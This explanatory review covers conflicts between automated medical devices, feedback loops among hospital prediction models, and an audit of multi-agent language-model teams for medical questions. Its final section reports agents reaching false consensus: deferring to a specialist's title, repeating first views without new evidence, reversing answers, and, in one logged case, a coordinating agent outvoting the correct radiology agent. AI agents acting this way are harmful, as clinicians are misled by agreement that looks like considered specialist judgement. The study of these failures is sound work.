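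An anaesthetist who wants deeper sedation may have to accept a lower blood pressure, and two people who set the devices separately could easily miss this trade-off. Each set point can be reasonable by itself and may be the one that the device's manual recommends.

### Advance notice of a change

Even when both devices can reach their targets, one can temporarily disturb what the other controls. In a simulation, a patient started with a blood pressure of 80 mmHg and a BIS of 70, and the BIS target was then lowered to 40. The sedation device gave more propofol, and blood pressure moved 11 mmHg away from its target before the fluid device corrected it. The disturbance lasted 25 minutes.

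Yin and colleagues repeated the simulation, this time sending the fluid device a message as soon as the sedation target changed. The device then gave the extra fluid before the blood pressure had fallen, and the largest deviation was only 2 mmHg. A message in the other direction also helped. When the blood pressure target rose from 77 to 86 mmHg, the largest deviation in BIS was 7 points without a message and 1.5 points with one. They acknowledge that 7 points is small but expect a larger effect if a surgeon's incision rouses the patient at the same moment.

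These figures are a best case because the researchers calculated the extra fluid from the same model that simulated the patient, with the same average parameters, so the dose was exactly right. A real device would have to estimate the dose for a patient whose responses it knows only roughly, and it might give too much. A message also cannot help when a pair of targets is outside the reachable region, because no timing of the doses can make them compatible.

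### Normal readings and an unsafe circulation

Simulating one average patient can show that a conflict is possible but not how many patients it would affect. Yin, Tivay and colleagues later created 100 virtual patients in *Hemodynamic Safety Assurance in Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care*. Each was a copy of the model with its own parameters, drawn at random from ranges estimated from sheep and human data. A virtual patient counted as safe if cardiac output stayed at or below 7 litres per minute and resistance stayed at or above 9 mmHg per litre per minute.

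All 100 patients stayed within these limits when either device worked alone, but 50 did not when both worked together. Adding the two devices' separate risks would have predicted no violations, so all 50 count as harm that occurs only when both devices are present.

Blood pressure and BIS gave no sign of the problem. In both groups the typical patient ended on target for both:

| | Highest cardiac output (average) | Lowest resistance (average) | Product |
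|---|---|---|---|
| Patients within the limits | 5.7 | 14.4 | 82 mmHg |
| Patients outside the limits | 8.5 | 9.4 | 80 mmHg |

The products are only approximate, because the highest output and the lowest resistance may not occur at the same moment. But they show how a patient whose circulation is safe can have almost the same blood pressure reading as one whose heart is pumping 50% more blood through widened vessels. Neither device measures output or resistance, so neither would sound an alarm.

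The 50% figure depends on the targets, and less ambitious ones would have produced fewer violations. In the researchers' main example, the patient starts at 77 mmHg with a BIS of 93, almost fully awake, and has to reach 90 mmHg and a BIS of 60. If the heart can pump at most 7 litres a minute, maintaining 90 mmHg requires a resistance of about 13 units (90 ÷ 7), and propofol lowers many patients' resistance below that. The researchers used their results to design an add-on controller that reduces unsafe doses.

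### Fast and slow devices

In *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices* (2026), the Maryland group and two FDA scientists examined how quickly each device reacts. The targets were 85 mmHg and a BIS of 60. Jafari Ozoumchelooei presented the analysis at a conference on military medicine.

The analysis had two steps. Steady-state reachability asks whether a patient could remain at the targets without breaking the limits on cardiac output and resistance. For 86% of the virtual patients the answer was yes. Dynamic reachability asks whether the devices can bring the patient there safely, and it adds two limits: blood pressure must not dip too low on the way, and BIS must not rise too high. The researchers built a fast and a slow version of each device and simulated all four pairings. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke each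 limit:

| Fluid device | Sedation device | Blood pressure too low | BIS too high | Output too high | Resistance too low | Any limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2% | 0% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Fast | Slow | 0% | 23% | 23% | 21% | 40% |
| Slow | Fast | 59% | 0% | 18% | 14% | 66% |
| Slow | Slow | 19% | 0% | 19% | 14% | 34% |

When a fast fluid device is paired with a slow sedation device, the fluid dilutes the propofol before the sedation device can replace it, so the patient may start to wake. If the sedation device is the faster one, the propofol widens the blood vessels before the fluid device can fill them, and blood pressure drops. This second failure was much more common and is probably more dangerous for a patient who has already lost blood.

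The table also allows an estimate of how many violations a clinician would miss by watching only blood pressure and BIS. With two fast devices, 18% of runs broke some limit, but only 2% showed low blood pressure and none showed a high BIS. In the other 16%, only output or resistance was out of range, so the clinician would miss the violation. Such hidden violations occurred in 17% of runs with fast fluid and slow sedation, 7% with slow fluid and fast sedation, and 15% with two slow devices. Two fast devices produced the fewest violations overall but the largest proportion of hidden ones, about eight in nine. Jafari Ozoumchelooei suggests that patients may need additional measurements.

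### Do the figures include patients who could not reach the targets?

For 14% of the virtual patients, no pair of devices could have safely held 85 mmHg and a BIS of 60. It is unclear from the slides whether the table includes these patients. If it does, unsuitable targets account for most of the 18% for two fast devices, and the devices' speed adds little.

The numbers fit that reading. If the table includes these patients and each of them breaks a limit in every pairing, then at least 14% of runs in every row must break the output or resistance limit, and they do. Violations of these two limits also vary much less between pairings than blood pressure violations do, as one would expect if the same patients kept causing them. But this pattern doesn't prove it, because patients who could reach the targets might break the same limits on the way.

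Subtracting the 14% gives the failure rate among patients who could have reached the targets:

| Fluid / sedation | If the table includes the 14% | If it leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Fast / fast | 5% | 18% |
| Fast / slow | 30% | 40% |
| Slow / fast | 60% | 66% |
| Slow / slow | 23% | 34% |

The order of the pairings is the same either way, but for two fast devices the difference between 5% and 18% could affect a hospital's decision. At 5%, the hospital could remove most of the danger by choosing better targets, while at 18% it would also have to change how the devices work.

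### Are matched speeds safer?

Jafari Ozoumchelooei concludes that devices with matched speeds performed better. On average, 26% of runs with matched devices broke a limit, compared with 53% of runs with mismatched ones. Most of that gap comes from the worst pairing, slow fluid with fast sedation. Two slow devices broke a limit in 34% of runs, little better than the 40% for fast fluid with slow sedation. The slides do not give the number of virtual patients, but if there were 100, as in the earlier study, that difference would be six patients.

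The speed of the fluid device matters almost as much as whether the two devices' speeds match. Averaging the rows gives 29% with fast fluid and 50% with slow fluid. Blood pressure fell too low in 19% of runs with two slow devices but in at most 2% of runs with fast fluid. One possible explanation is that the slow sedation device still acts faster than the slow fluid device. The pair would then not really be matched, and its failures should resemble those of slow fluid with fast sedation. The failures are similar in that blood pressure falls too low in some runs of both pairings, and BIS never rises too high in either.

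A better rule for this pair might be that the fluid device has to keep up with the sedation device. Testing that rule would require running each device at more than two speeds. The percentages also count every breach equally, whether the pressure dips slightly below the limit for a few seconds or falls far below it for ten minutes.

The slides list other limitations. The researchers designed the controllers for this analysis and did not tune them for use on patients, and nobody has validated the findings clinically. A commercial fluid device might react faster or slower than either version here. To use the result, a hospital would need the makers' figures for how fast their devices respond, measured in the same way.

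### The extra fluid and propofol

Running both devices together raised the median amount of fluid given by at least 20% and the median amount of propofol by at least 75%, compared with running each device alone. Jafari Ozoumchelooei interprets these increases as a sign that the devices may act against each other.

Some of the increase would occur even if the two devices coordinated perfectly. Propofol widens blood vessels, so a sedated patient needs more fluid than an unsedated one to reach the same blood pressure. A patient who receives fluid also needs more propofol to reach the same BIS. The comparison with each device alone therefore combines the effect of giving both treatments with the effect of controlling them separately. To distinguish these effects, the researchers could compare the two devices' doses with those of a single controller that manages both treatments.

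### Random samples and proofs

All 100 virtual patients in the earlier study were safe with one device. That is reassuring, but it does not establish that every possible patient would be. If 3% of patients were at risk, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a sample of 1,000, the same would be true if 0.3% were at risk, and no sample size can bring that percentage to zero. A worst-case analysis needs to find even a rare patient with an extreme combination of traits.

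Instead of simulating patients one at a time, an analyst can calculate with ranges of values. For propofol, the analyst specifies the lowest and highest plausible rates at which a patient clears the drug, then computes a region that contains every course the patient's drug level could take. If the region contains no unsafe levels, no patient within those ranges is in danger. *Robustness of Safety for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) did this for a propofol model with uncertain parameters, and the computation took 0.32 seconds on a laptop.

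Such regions are usually somewhat too large, because calculating them exactly would be too difficult. The method can therefore raise false alarms but should not miss a real danger in the model. Too many false alarms would make a device so cautious that it undertreats patients. Falsification searches deliberately for a case that breaks the requirement, as a compromise between sampling at random and covering every case. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies falsification to this problem of excessive caution.

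Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2014) also verified a system of linked devices in *Model-driven safety analysis of closed-loop medical systems*. The system includes a pump that lets patients give themselves doses of an opioid painkiller. Too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing. According to mLab, the group's page at the University of Pennsylvania, a pulse oximeter, a sensor usually clipped to the finger, measures heart rate and blood oxygen. A program called the supervisor reads these values and can signal the pump to stop. Without that signal, the pump keeps delivering the drug at its programmed rate.

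A patient's oxygen level changes continuously, while messages and commands occur at separate moments and may be late. Pajic and colleagues therefore used two models. They simulated a detailed model that included the patient's body, and they applied model checking to a simpler model of mainly the timing. In model checking, a program explores every sequence of events that a model allows. The simpler model was a timed automaton, which describes each device as a set of states and uses clocks to limit how long the device may stay in each.

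The two models can work together, as in this example with invented times. Suppose the detailed model shows that, for the most sensitive patient, the pump must stop within 100 seconds of the first low oxygen reading. The sensor can add a delay of up to 20 seconds, the supervisor 5, the network 10 and the pump 5. The model checker confirms that no order of events can delay the stop beyond 40 seconds, so every modelled patient is safe. If someone later installs a sensor that averages its readings over 90 seconds, the stop could take 110 seconds and the proof would fail, even though the new sensor may be more accurate.

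The argument works only if every danger in the detailed model also appears in the simpler one. The University of Pennsylvania group reports that the two models share the timing behaviour on which safety depends, so the result errs on the side of caution. The group also designed the system to remain safe if the network fails and the stop signal never arrives. A pump can do this, for example, by running only for short periods and needing new permission to continue after each one.

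A proof would be much harder for the fluid and sedation devices because both add treatment and react to each other's effects, whereas the supervisor in the opioid system can only stop a drug. The 2022 model of the patient has 15 fitted parameters, not counting those for how propofol spreads through the body. Testing every combination of their lowest and highest values would take 32,768 (2¹⁵) simulations and could still miss a dangerous combination of intermediate values.

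Nobody can prove that the four pairings are safe for all modelled patients at 85 mmHg and a BIS of 60, because they were unsafe for some patients in the simulations. Sampling is therefore an easy way to find a conflict, and a proof is worth the effort once a designer has changed the devices or their targets and sampling no longer finds any violations. The proof would still cover only patients the model can represent, so it would depend on the dilution effect, for which the evidence is weak.

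### Independent devices in the operating theatre

The simulations predict frequent trouble, yet anaesthetists have run several independent devices on real patients without obvious harm. Joosten, Delaporte and colleagues (2016) described what they believed was the first case in which separate closed-loop devices controlled a patient's anaesthesia and fluid. Joosten (2019) followed with a pilot study in major vascular surgery. Its registration, Erasme University Hospital's *Fully Automated Anesthesia, Analgesia and Fluid Management* (2016), lists interactions between the two devices as an outcome, especially during low blood pressure. The researchers had therefore identified the right danger in advance, but they enrolled only 13 patients.

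*Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020) reports a later randomized trial, which recruited 90 patients aged 60 or over having planned surgery at a hospital in Brussels. In one group, anaesthetists adjusted everything by hand. In the other, one device gave propofol and the painkiller remifentanil to keep BIS between 40 and 60, a second gave fluid, and a third controlled the ventilator.

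The automated group spent more time in the target range for BIS and ended surgery with less excess fluid. It also received less propofol, though more remifentanil. Mean blood pressure was below 60 mmHg only about 1% of the time in both groups. The researchers attributed no adverse events to the devices. Patients in the automated group also did slightly better on a test of memory and thinking a week later, but the difference was no longer statistically significant under a different analysis.

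These results do not contradict the simulations, because several features of the trial weakened the cycle:

- The fluid device aimed mainly to optimize stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. In the simulations, the fluid device aimed at a blood pressure. When propofol lowers pressure by widening the arteries, a device that follows stroke volume has less reason to give fluid. The link does not disappear, because propofol also widens the veins, which can reduce stroke volume.
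- The fluid device gave 100 ml at a time and corrected its predictions according to how the patient had responded. It also had a daily limit of 33 ml per kilogram for the colloid.
- The sedation device had upper limits for both drugs, and could respond to a small rise in BIS by giving only more remifentanil.
- Anaesthetists gave drugs that narrow the blood vessels by hand whenever they thought them necessary. They could treat low blood pressure without fluid, an option that neither simulated device had.

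Anaesthetists also raised the upper limits for propofol in 9 of the 45 patients and for remifentanil in 13. The researchers did not report how often dilution by fluid was the reason, and painful moments in an operation may explain many of these cases. But in at least 13 patients, a device reached its limit and an anaesthetist had to intervene. The three clinicians who managed the automated group were experts in these devices, and the researchers note that running all three devices at once takes practice.

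The trial therefore provides good evidence against the strongest claim, that independent devices will inevitably drive each other to dangerous doses. It provides much weaker evidence about rare harm. If interactions injured 6% of patients, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of 45 patients was injured (0.94⁴⁵ ≈ 0.06). The trial also excluded patients with irregular heartbeats and the most severe illnesses, and anaesthetists could take over the fluid during sudden bleeding. These conditions are very different from those of a wounded soldier with a pressure-guided fluid device and no anaesthetist.

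Two of the researchers own part of Sironis, which developed the fluid device, and they and Joosten are consultants for the company that licensed it. Independent evidence is still limited even for single devices. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann searched for trials up to November 2022 and, in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, call the technology a research tool whose balance of risk and benefit is uncertain.

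### Five automated systems and three pigs

In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) kept three healthy pigs under anaesthesia for 72 hours each while five automated subsystems controlled fluid, breathing, blood sugar, calcium and blood acidity. People still turned the animals, cleared their airways and took blood samples, but nobody was allowed to change a setting that the subsystems controlled, which removed almost all of the human fallback.

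The pigs remained stable, and the researchers found no damage afterwards. Blood sugar and exhaled carbon dioxide were each within the normal range in 98% of measurements, acidity in 89% and calcium in 73%.

Calcium control did worst, partly because when the fluid subsystem raised its rate, the calcium level fell and the calcium subsystem responded only much later. When the fluid subsystem cut its rate sharply, the sugar solution was less diluted and the blood sugar level rose. In both cases, one device changed the dilution of a substance that another device controlled. This is the first half of the fluid and propofol cycle, observed in living animals.

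The delay also supports the concern about mismatched speeds. The fluid subsystem could check the animal again after 15 minutes, but the calcium subsystem received a blood result only every two hours. A faster calcium pump would not have helped much, because it would have acted on the same outdated result. A hospital comparing the speeds of two devices has to count the time between measurements as well as pump response time.

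Another chain of effects began outside the devices, with the pig's position. To decide whether a pig needed fluid, the fluid subsystem briefly raised the pressure in the pig's lungs and measured how much its blood pressure changed. The change was much larger when the pigs lay on their backs, so the subsystem gave more fluid. Turning a pig onto its back could therefore lower its calcium, even though the fluid subsystem did not manage calcium.

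The study cannot test the second half of the fluid and propofol cycle, because the animals received other anaesthetics at a fixed rate. It also provides little information about how often interactions cause injury. Klingert and colleagues emphasize their total of 216 hours of treatment, but those hours came from only three healthy animals. Even if half of all patients were vulnerable to a harmful interaction, a group of three would have a one in eight chance of including none of them.

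## What happens when several prediction models guide care in one hospital?

The calcium pump in the pig experiment acted on blood results that could be two hours old. Doctors who rely on prediction models can face the same problem, because each risk score describes the patient at one moment, and treatment prompted by another model may have changed the patient's condition since.

Suppose an intensive care unit uses one model to predict acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and another to predict death. At 8 a.m. both flag the same patient. A doctor responds to the kidney warning by giving fluid and stopping a drug that damages the kidneys. By 10 a.m. the patient's blood pressure has risen, but the displayed risk of death is still based on the 8 a.m. readings. A colleague who acts on it may give treatment the patient no longer needs.

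Models can also affect one another through the hospital's records, over months or years. If the doctor's treatment works, the record will show a patient who had dangerous blood results and recovered. A model later trained on such records will underestimate the risk that similar patients would face without treatment.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls this change in the recorded outcome a label inversion. It appears to be the first detailed study of both routes. Vaid and colleagues drew on about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, to simulate what would have happened if doctors had used the models. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, appeared in *Annals of Internal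 Medicine* in 2023.

In the simulation, the intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that doctors act on, and the effective intervention rate is the share where they act and prevent the outcome. The researchers tried values of 0, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 75%.

### Retraining on changed records

To study retraining, Vaid and colleagues built a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care and set its threshold low enough to flag 90% of the patients who died. They simulated the model's use, changed the recorded outcomes, retrained it on the altered records, and repeated this over ten periods.

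After one retraining at an effective intervention rate of 5%, specificity (the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. This 39% relative loss of specificity is the top of the 9% to 39% range in the journal version. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at a 5% intervention rate and 0.41 at 50%.

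The average loss was already 0.12 at the lowest rate and rose only to 0.19 when the rate increased tenfold. These averages do not support the study's claim that the loss is directly proportional to how much doctors use the model and how useful it is.

One possible reason is that the researchers also simulated neglect. They assumed that staff would pay less attention to patients whom the model had not flagged, so they recorded a death for 1% of the unflagged patients who had actually survived. They used the same 1% at every effective intervention rate. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, then at a 5% rate the simulation removes four or five deaths through successful treatment and adds about four through neglect. The added deaths especially reduce specificity because these patients looked healthy, and a model that must still flag 90% of deaths may need a much lower threshold to include them.

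Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also impaired models with little or no neglect, so neglect cannot fully explain the impairment. But the 0.27 figure should not be attributed to successful treatment alone.

Leaving a model unchanged is also unsafe, because patients and medical practice change. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts when the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of alerts. Retraining is the usual remedy for such a change.

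### When one model changes another's training data

In the next test, doctors first used a model that predicted kidney injury. A developer then used the resulting records to train a second model, which predicted death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had come within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The researchers assumed that using the first model could have prevented these deaths.

| Effective intervention rate of the kidney model | Deaths changed to survival | Specificity of the new death model |
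|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 185 | 0.54 |

A hospital could easily overlook this loss if it relied on the usual summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts death, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. The AUC fell by at most about 4%, from 0.86 to 0.83.

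The simulation probably overstates the effect of this pair of models, because kidney injury is often a sign of severe illness and preventing it would not save every patient who would have died within three days. But a real hospital may also have models for sepsis, pneumonia and other conditions that lead to death, and each could change some of the same records.

### Two predictions about one patient

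In the third test, doctors used the kidney and death models at the same time. Whenever a doctor acted on one prediction, the researchers counted the other as invalid, because it described the patient before treatment. There were 23,053 predictions, and the accuracy figures fit best if that means 23,053 for each model.

| | 10% intervention rate | 75% intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid kidney-injury predictions | 118 | 5,841 |
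| Invalid death predictions | 141 | 6,962 |
| Effective accuracy, kidney injury | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Effective accuracy, death | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct. At 75%, it had fallen by 25% for kidney injury and 28% for death, almost the same as the shares of predictions counted as invalid (25% and 30%). The fall therefore mostly reflects those invalid predictions and adds little additional evidence.

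In the study by Vaid and colleagues, invalid predictions seem to increase roughly with the square of how often doctors follow the models' advice, rather than "exponentially" as the paper says. When adherence rises 7.5-fold, from 10% to 75%, invalid kidney predictions rise about 49-fold, which is close to the square of 7.5 (56). One would expect this pattern if a conflict requires doctors to act on both predictions. If acting on one were enough, the number would rise only about 7.5-fold.

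A rough formula supports this reading. If doctors act on each prediction with probability r, they act on both with probability r², and each prediction has an even chance of coming second:

invalid predictions per model ≈ 23,053 × r² ÷ 2

This gives 115 at 10% and 6,484 at 75%, close to the simulated numbers for both models. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that doctors could act on every prediction and leaves out a third, dummy model that was running in the simulation.

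Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and the article's text gives numbers only for 10% and 75%. The researchers also simulated 20% and 50%, where the two explanations predict very different results. These are the values on curves drawn through both reported points for kidney injury:

| Intervention rate | Close to a square | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 65 |
| 20% | about 450 | about 220 |
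| 50% | about 2,700 | about 1,300 |

The top row alone rules out a strictly exponential curve. If doctors act on no predictions, no prediction can become invalid, yet the curve gives 65.

A pilot study in which few doctors trust the models will underestimate how many conflicts occur at higher adherence. A hospital that saw 118 conflicts at 10% adherence might expect 885 at 75% if it assumed that conflicts rise in proportion to adherence, but the simulation produced 5,841. Hospitals can prepare by running both models silently, before clinicians see any output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends silent testing to check accuracy and the number of alerts, and it would also show how often both models flag the same patient.

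### What the simulation leaves out

The count of invalid predictions depends on three strong assumptions: that acting on one prediction always invalidates the other, however little the action changes the patient; that doctors act on predictions in random order; and that nobody compares the two pieces of advice or waits for an updated score.

Real care will often be better than this. A doctor at the bedside may see both warnings and choose one treatment that suits both. Stopping a drug that harms the kidneys may barely change the risk of death from a head injury. Some models, such as Epic's sepsis model, also recalculate often, so an outdated score may soon be replaced. An invalid prediction might also do no harm, leading only to an extra blood test. The figures for 75% adherence are best read as a worst case under these assumptions, not as a forecast.

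Vaid and colleagues defend the higher rates as more realistic, because acting on a prediction can change the patient even if it does not prevent the outcome. They are more worried about models that produce all their scores in a batch every few hours, and about outpatient clinics, where a score can guide treatment for months before anyone updates it.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

In the simulation, successful treatment makes a model look worse. A model can also look better than it is, which is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate.

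van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients from side effects, so it uses a model to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, who then get no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

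With invented numbers, and equally many patients in each group, six-month survival might change like this:

| Tumour | Before, when everyone received radiotherapy | After, when only slow-growing tumours did |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months, while the model's AUC for predicting survival rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model's ranking becomes more accurate because the patients who lost treatment already had the poorer outlook, and more of them now die.

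Calibration can also mislead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that, in a simple setting, a model that changes which patients get treatment can stay perfectly calibrated only if the change has no effect on outcomes, so a hospital should not take unchanged calibration as a sign that a model is helping. Their proofs cover a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

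Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model, and it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

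A second model could spread the error to other decisions. If a developer used the same records to build a program that allocates intensive care beds, it would also give transplant patients very low survival estimates, and they might lose access to a bed as well as to ECMO. Staff could easily mistake the two models' matching estimates for independent confirmation.

### Which model caused the change?

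A hospital that uses several models may see that one has become less accurate but not be able to tell why. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes a correction that estimates what would have happened to patients without the model.

Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 60 would develop septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat more of them because of the alerts and prevent 24 cases. Only 36 of the 200 alerts now appear correct, or 18%. Adding back the prevented cases gives the true figure:

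(36 + 24) ÷ 200 = 30%

The 24 is the difficult part to estimate, and Ansari and colleagues do so from the treatment's effect and the change in how many patients receive it. In their simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of correct alerts was about 65% too low in relative terms. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

In one scenario, a hospital added a new model or laboratory test that prompted the same treatment as the first model. The share of the first model's alerts that were correct then appeared to fall, even when that model had no effect on treatment. A hospital that monitored only the first model might retrain or remove it because of a change caused by the new model or test.

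The correction worked in this scenario too, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether hidden differences between patients have distorted that estimate. It also assumes one prediction per patient, which excludes models that recalculate a score throughout a hospital stay.

### Possible remedies

Vaid and colleagues list several remedies, most of which have a serious drawback:

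| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Record which predictions doctors act on | The hospital would have to stop using its models until its software can do this. |
| Tell the model which patients had such a prediction | The model can rely too heavily on this item and do worse on new patients after retraining. |
| Leave those patients out of the training data | Serious outcomes, already rare, become rarer still. |
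| Use fewer models for each patient | Patients lose whatever benefit the other models offered. |
| Predict over 12 hours instead of three days | Few outcomes happen so soon, so there is less to train on. |
| Reissue every prediction after a change in care | Collecting fresh data each time is expensive. |

The researchers tested two of these remedies, telling the model about earlier predictions and leaving patients out, both for retraining and for the new death model. Neither fully restored performance. When many treatments had succeeded, the remedies made no noticeable difference to the new death model.

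Using fewer models may reduce conflicts more than expected, because going from six models to three cuts the number of pairs that could conflict from 15 to three.

Reissuing predictions is the most direct way to deal with outdated scores, but it could also repeat alerts that nurses already have too little time to answer. A hospital could limit this by alerting staff only when an updated score changes the advice.

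Better model design could also help. *The risks of risk assessment* recommends that models meant to guide treatment estimate the risk under each treatment option. A doctor would then see, for instance, the risk of death with and without extra fluid. This is harder with several models because treatments combine. Three treatments that a patient may or may not receive make eight combinations, and the records may contain very few patients for some of them.

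Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to measure a model's benefit to patients in a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Balcarcel and colleagues agree in principle but warn that such trials take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The hospital may also have added other models by then, and the trial would not have tested that combination.

### Evidence from working hospitals

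No published study appears to have measured two deployed models invalidating each other's predictions, and few hospitals could do so. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The closest evidence comes from MedLog, a system that records each use of a model, including the inputs, the output, the person or program that requested it and, where possible, what happened next. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A global log for medical AI*. They tried it at four sites, including an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warns of failing circulation or breathing.

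In the four hours after BEACON raised an alarm for failing circulation, the lactate testing rate was 74%, compared with 60% in control periods. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and BEACON uses it to calculate risk. The increase suggests that the model influences the data it later receives, but Noori and colleagues point out that doctors may have noticed the same deterioration and ordered the tests anyway.

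The study also found that the risk score fell as lactate results got older, even when patients were not getting better. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Earlier tests on stored data had found only a small effect, partly because they excluded times when lactate measurements were missing.

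This fault could make an otherwise harmless second program dangerous. Suppose the hospital installs software that advises against unnecessary blood tests. For a stable patient with a low BEACON score, it recommends delaying the next lactate test. As the last result ages, the score falls further, which seems to justify a longer delay. The patient could deteriorate without an alarm, even though the testing software followed its rules. This example also shows a weakness in reissuing predictions, because a score recalculated from old data can be more misleading than the one it replaces.

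At Mount Sinai, MedLog tracked an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss appointments. For appointments that staff had changed after booking, the predicted chance of a missed visit was 10.2 percentage points higher, but the actual rate was only 3.8 points higher. A scheduling agent that moved many appointments could therefore lead the clinic to expect far more empty slots than it would get. If managers overbooked in response, patients would wait longer.

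## What do experiments with groups of language-model agents show?

Prediction models output numbers, so researchers can trace their effects through hospital records. Language-model agents also send each other sentences, which are much harder to model in advance.

The simulated patient on fluid and propofol already had too many combinations of parameters to test them all, and messages can vary far more. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It may have 50,000 to choose from, so a 20-token message could take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Most would be nonsense, but small differences between sensible messages can matter, as when a patient's agent leaves chest pain out of an appointment request. An agent may also answer the same message differently each time, because language models usually choose each token partly at random.

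Researchers give language-model agents a clinical task with a known answer, run the agents alone and together, insert an error, and compare the results.

### Alone, side by side and together

The result depends heavily on what the team is compared with. Suppose agents have to decide how urgently a fracture needs treatment, and each is right 90% of the time with the correct X-ray label and 30% of the time with a wrong one. These numbers are invented. In the last column below, the single agent or one of the three agents receives the wrong label.

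| | All labels correct | One wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90% | 30% |
| Three agents that vote without any contact | 97% | 86% |
| Three agents that discuss the case | 97% | 78% |

Three agents with no contact reach 86% by voting, because two of them have the correct label (the calculation assumes that their errors are independent). With discussion, they reach only 78%, eight points lower. An experiment without the no-contact comparison in the middle row would have missed this drop, because 78% looks like strong protection next to the single agent's 30%.

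### An audit of medical teams

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines how teams of agents reach their answers as well as whether the answers are right. The audit, called MedAgentAudit, covers six published team designs. In a typical design, several agents play medical specialists and comment on the case, and a coordinating agent sums up. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6V, Qwen-3 and Qwen-3VL, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, half about medical images.

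The researchers began with 3,600 logs of such discussions. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 of them, and two clinicians merged its labels into ten kinds of failure. Two clinicians then read another 360 logs independently and found no other kinds. Their agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To measure how often each failure occurs, the researchers ran 14,400 new cases in which Gemini-3-Flash audited the agents' work at set points. The table gives the share of cases in which it found each failure at least once, counting only the cases it checked for that failure.

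| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Reports something that contradicts the text or image | 16.6% |
| Reading the case | Ignores the image or the question | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Team lacks the right specialist | 22.7% |
| Discussion | Specialist offers only general knowledge | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Repeats first views without new evidence | 98.4% |
| Discussion | Leaves contradictory claims unresolved | 9.3% |
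| Decision | Overrules a correct minority | 5.1% |
| Decision | Relies on an agent's title instead of evidence | 28.8% |
| Decision | Ignores conflicts between the reasons for an agreed answer | 5.5% |
| Decision | Reverses an earlier answer without new evidence | 18.5% |

Several of these failures can lead to false consensus, in which agents agree because they repeat or defer to one another instead of checking the evidence. A clinician who sees only the final answer may mistake it for the considered opinion of several specialists.

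### A correct answer outvoted

In one logged case, three agents running on GLM-4.6V had to decide from a scan whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged:

1. The radiology agent answered that they were, and added that a mass might be pressing on the brain.
2. The cardiology and internal medicine agents both described the ventricles as normal.
3. The coordinating agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that expertise in imaging was relevant.
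4. It then chose "not enlarged", because two of the three agents had given that answer.

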